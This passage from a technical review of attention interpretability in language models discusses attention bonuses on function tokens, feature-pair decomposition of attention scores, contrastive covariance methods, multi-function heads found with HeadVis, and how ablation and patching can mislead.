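With δ at 2, they report that attention to function tokens five tokens back rose by 16% to 24% relative to a small starting value. The average weight rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in LLaMA-3.2-1B. The bonus therefore moved only 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points of a position's attention to the token at that distance. The table shows the reported effects.

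| Model | Effect of the bonus |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | Up to 5.0 points worse |
| OPT-1.3B | Up to 2.8 points better at short distances and up to 1.5 points worse at longer ones |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention is "largely descriptive rather than prescriptive", and that function tokens matter because of the information in their vectors, not the attention they receive. This fits Geva and colleagues' evidence that a vector's content matters a great deal, but Dangal and Shakya's experiment only weakly supports such a general claim.

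The paper doesn't define the outcome in the table. The table reports "degradation" in percentage points, but the only degradation the paper defines is the decline in attention with distance, which isn't a measure of the model's behaviour. The results for the LLaMA models also come from only two random seeds each, and Dangal and Shakya themselves call the harm to the larger model preliminary.

The size of the shift is also puzzling. A bonus of 2 multiplies the exponential of a token's score by about 7.4. If function tokens together had half of a head's attention beforehand, the bonus should raise each one's weight by 76%, and by more if they had less. The starting weights are nearly the same as the study's averages for *all* tokens five positions back (0.0113 and 0.0110), so the check may have included tokens other than function tokens. Dangal and Shakya did not check the shift at distances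 of 40 to 90 tokens, where they found no benefit.

Dangal and Shakya also tested whether the decline in attention predicts how well models retrieve facts. Each model had to rank the right made-up name above three others from the text. With the fact 80 tokens back, OPT succeeded in 84.0% of trials and LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5%. LLaMA's lower score is what its steeper decline in attention would predict, although Dangal and Shakya say the result is the opposite of what the attention curves would predict. With the fact 10 tokens back, both models succeeded only about 36% of the time, even though average attention was much higher there. This is better evidence that attention doesn't predict retrieval, but the spacing between the facts also changed with the distance.

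If the null results hold up, they are evidence against using average attention to a class of tokens as a measure of that class's causal importance. They don't show that individual weights have no effect, because a uniform bonus changes useful and useless weights together, and a benefit in one head may offset harm in another.

### What an attention score leaves out

An attention weight shows where a head attended, but not what information it moved, which depends on the value vectors. It also doesn't show why the head attended there, because the dot product of the query and the key combines every match and mismatch between the two vectors into one number. In *Progress on Attention*, an informal note from Anthropic, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues say the core remaining problem in their work on attention is understanding why models attend where they do.

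*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, Anthropic, July 2025) presents a method that splits each attention score into contributions from pairs of features. A feature is a direction in the residual stream that tends to be active for a recognisable kind of content, such as the colour yellow. The features come from sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

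Suppose the vector at the attending position is a sum of features $d_m$ with strengths $a_m$, and the vector at the other position is a sum of features $d_n$ with strengths $b_n$. Leaving out the constant divisor, the score is:

$$s=\sum_{m,n}a_m\,b_n\left(d_m^{T}W_{QK}\,d_n\right)+\text{bias and error terms}$$

The matrix $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. Each term in the sum is the contribution of one pair of features, and the error terms cover what the autoencoder did not capture. If "yellow" has a strength of 2 at one position, "banana" has a strength of 3 at the other, and the head's parameters give the pair a factor of 0.5, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. If "red" and "banana" have a factor of −0.5, replacing "yellow" with an equally strong "red" lowers the score by 6.

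Kamath and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. They asked it to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?", and it answered "Yes". When they replaced "yellow" with "red", it answered "No". They had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and then compare it with the colour in the question, but found no clear evidence of this.

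Instead, they found two groups of heads that attend from the colour to "banana". In "concordance heads", pairing yellow with banana raises the attention score and pairing red with banana lowers it. These heads pass on a signal that the property is plausible. In "discordance heads", the effects are reversed, and the heads pass on a signal that the statement is wrong. The features at "banana" were not clearly different between the two prompts, so the difference in the answer seemed to depend on which heads attended there.

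Kamath and colleagues tested this by changing the input to these heads' queries, strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Because they changed only what the heads used to compute their queries, this is good evidence that the attention caused the answer to change. Turning a "No" into a "Yes" required a stronger intervention on the concordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several things may have to match before the model answers "Yes", while a single mismatch can be enough for a "No".

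The concordance heads also seem to check some sums. When the model judged whether "18+5=23" was correct, features for numbers five apart interacted with the "5" and raised these heads' scores.

### Competition between positions and features chosen in advance

A token's attention weight depends on the scores of all the other tokens as well as its own, so splitting its score into features doesn't fully explain the weight. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this with a method that divides the vectors at the attending and attended positions into contributions from earlier parts of the model. The method ranks these contributions by their effect on the weight after the softmax, then removes them one at a time until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed contributions are the ones that caused the head to attend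 to that token.

Franco and colleagues applied this to prompts like the one about Alice and Bob. The causes of attention depended strongly on which name came first in GPT-2, but more on small changes of wording in Pythia-160M. A head can therefore produce similar attention for different reasons in two versions of the same task. In an automatic test, 63% of the contributions in GPT-2 small were rated interpretable, but only 31% in the larger Gemma-2 2B.

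Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, use a simpler method that requires no trained dictionary of features. The researcher chooses a property, such as belonging to the category that a prompt asks about, and compares keys that have it with keys that don't:

$$\Delta C=E\left[qk^{T}\mid\text{match}\right]-E\left[qk^{T}\mid\text{no match}\right]$$

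Each $qk^T$ is a matrix of the products of every query entry with every key entry. If everything else is the same on average in the two groups, it cancels out, and the difference $\Delta C$ contains only what the match adds. A standard decomposition of $\Delta C$ then gives the directions in the queries and keys that carry the property. In small models built around known properties, the method recovered the right number of directions if the head had enough dimensions to keep the properties separate.

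Lee and colleagues studied attention heads in Llama 3.1-8B that pick out items of a requested category from a list. Each of five categories, such as fruits and animals, needed only one direction. When the prompt asked for fruits, swapping the components along these five directions between the keys of a fruit and an animal moved much of the attention from the fruit to the animal. Swapping the components along five random directions had much less effect.

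They also used prompts that place items in labelled boxes and then ask which box holds an item, such as the jam. Some heads used both the box's place in the order and the word "jam" to attend to the right box. Order was represented in two or three directions and word identity in nine or ten. Swapping either set of directions moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it. An attention map would show the same line to the box whether the head used order, word identity or both.

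These tests show why the heads attended to certain tokens, but because they measured only attention, they don't show whether the model's answer would also have changed. The method can also find only properties the researcher thought to look for.

### Heads that do more than their names suggest

Researchers often name a head after the task on which they found it. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an Anthropic tool that shows what a head does across a broad sample of text and the feature interactions behind its attention.

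Luger and colleagues looked again at a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier work had linked to measuring the width of a line of text. The head attends from one line break to the previous one, but also between the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and between the parts of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability". Its queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for the three behaviours, so the researchers are fairly confident that the behaviours are unrelated.

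An ablation is harder to interpret if the head does several jobs. Removing the line-width head might harm line-breaking, but it could also affect how the model handles dates and rare words. The name "line-width head" would then be misleading, because it describes only the task in which researchers found the head. The name "retrieval head" could mislead in the same way, since researchers identify these heads only by testing whether they copy from a hidden sentence.

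A closer look at the attention patterns and feature interactions suggested that the head handles all years from 1000 to 1999. But when Luger and colleagues tried different years in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only to years up to 1986.

A broader sample can also reveal that a head has a more general function. Earlier work had linked one head to multiple-choice questions, but none of the head's strongest examples contained such a question. The head seemed to find content that the model had marked as relevant and copy it, whether this was the right option in a quiz or the next speaker in a dialogue. Luger and colleagues think this is probably one behaviour, but they looked at only a handful of examples and haven't described it precisely enough to test.

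They also found a head that attends from a word to one that doesn't belong with it. In 98% of 185 sentences listing four cities in a country and one foreign city, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. But in ordinary text, the same head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a", which has no obvious connection to a country.

The text was about a trip to Zambia. An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity, and had written information about Zambia into the vector at "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With 51 other African countries, the median weight was 0.27. The later head was responding to information about Zambia at a position that the attention map labelled only as "a".

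### When interventions mislead

Removing a head can have little effect because a later head changes its behaviour in response and takes over. This differs from ordinary redundancy, where both heads were already doing the job. Kamath and colleagues think they encountered this with the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". When they suppressed a feature for the names of aunts and uncles in the keys of selected heads, the model began to predict other typical names for aunts.

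This required changing roughly 3% to 10% of the heads between the two tokens. When Kamath and colleagues held the attention patterns of all the other heads fixed, they needed to change fewer than half as many for the same effect. Fixing the patterns measures what the chosen heads do when the others can't adjust. If the others can adjust, an ablation measures what the whole model loses, so it can make a head look unimportant even though the model normally relies on it.

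Single heads may also be the wrong unit to remove. Jermyn and colleagues trained a replacement for an attention layer that describes the layer's activity in terms of features. When they restricted each feature to one head, it usually needed two to four times as many active features to be equally accurate. They present this as preliminary evidence that models spread some functions across several heads.

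The result also depends on what replaces the removed part. Suppose one entry of a head's output is always 10 for one kind of input and 12 for another. Setting it to zero gives later layers a value they never normally receive. Setting it to the average, 11, keeps it close to its normal values but removes the information about which kind of input it was. If the zero does a lot of damage and the average does none, the model probably depends on the head's constant contribution, not the information that varies.

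Patching a head's output with its output from another prompt removes only the information that differs between the two prompts. "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Japan is" both ask for a capital. A head that carries this part of the question might have the same output in both, so patching it would change nothing even if the model depended on it. To test that head, a researcher could use "The currency of France is" as the other prompt.

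Knockout also raises the other attention weights, because the remaining weights must still sum to 1. If a head gives 0.80 of its attention to the subject, 0.15 to the first token and 0.05 to "owned", blocking the subject raises "owned" to 0.25. Some of the change in the answer could come from these increases. Setting the subject's value vector to zero, the method used in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, avoids this because the other weights in that layer stay the same.

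Masking 50 heads or adding a bonus in every layer may also cause damage unrelated to the function under study, a problem that Kadem and Zheng call distribution shift. Intervening on random heads or directions is a useful control, but it may disturb the model less simply because those heads or directions are less active. Franco and colleagues report that their interventions hardly changed the residual stream's length and left its cosine similarity to the original close to 0.99, yet removing the contributions often measurably affected the model's performance.
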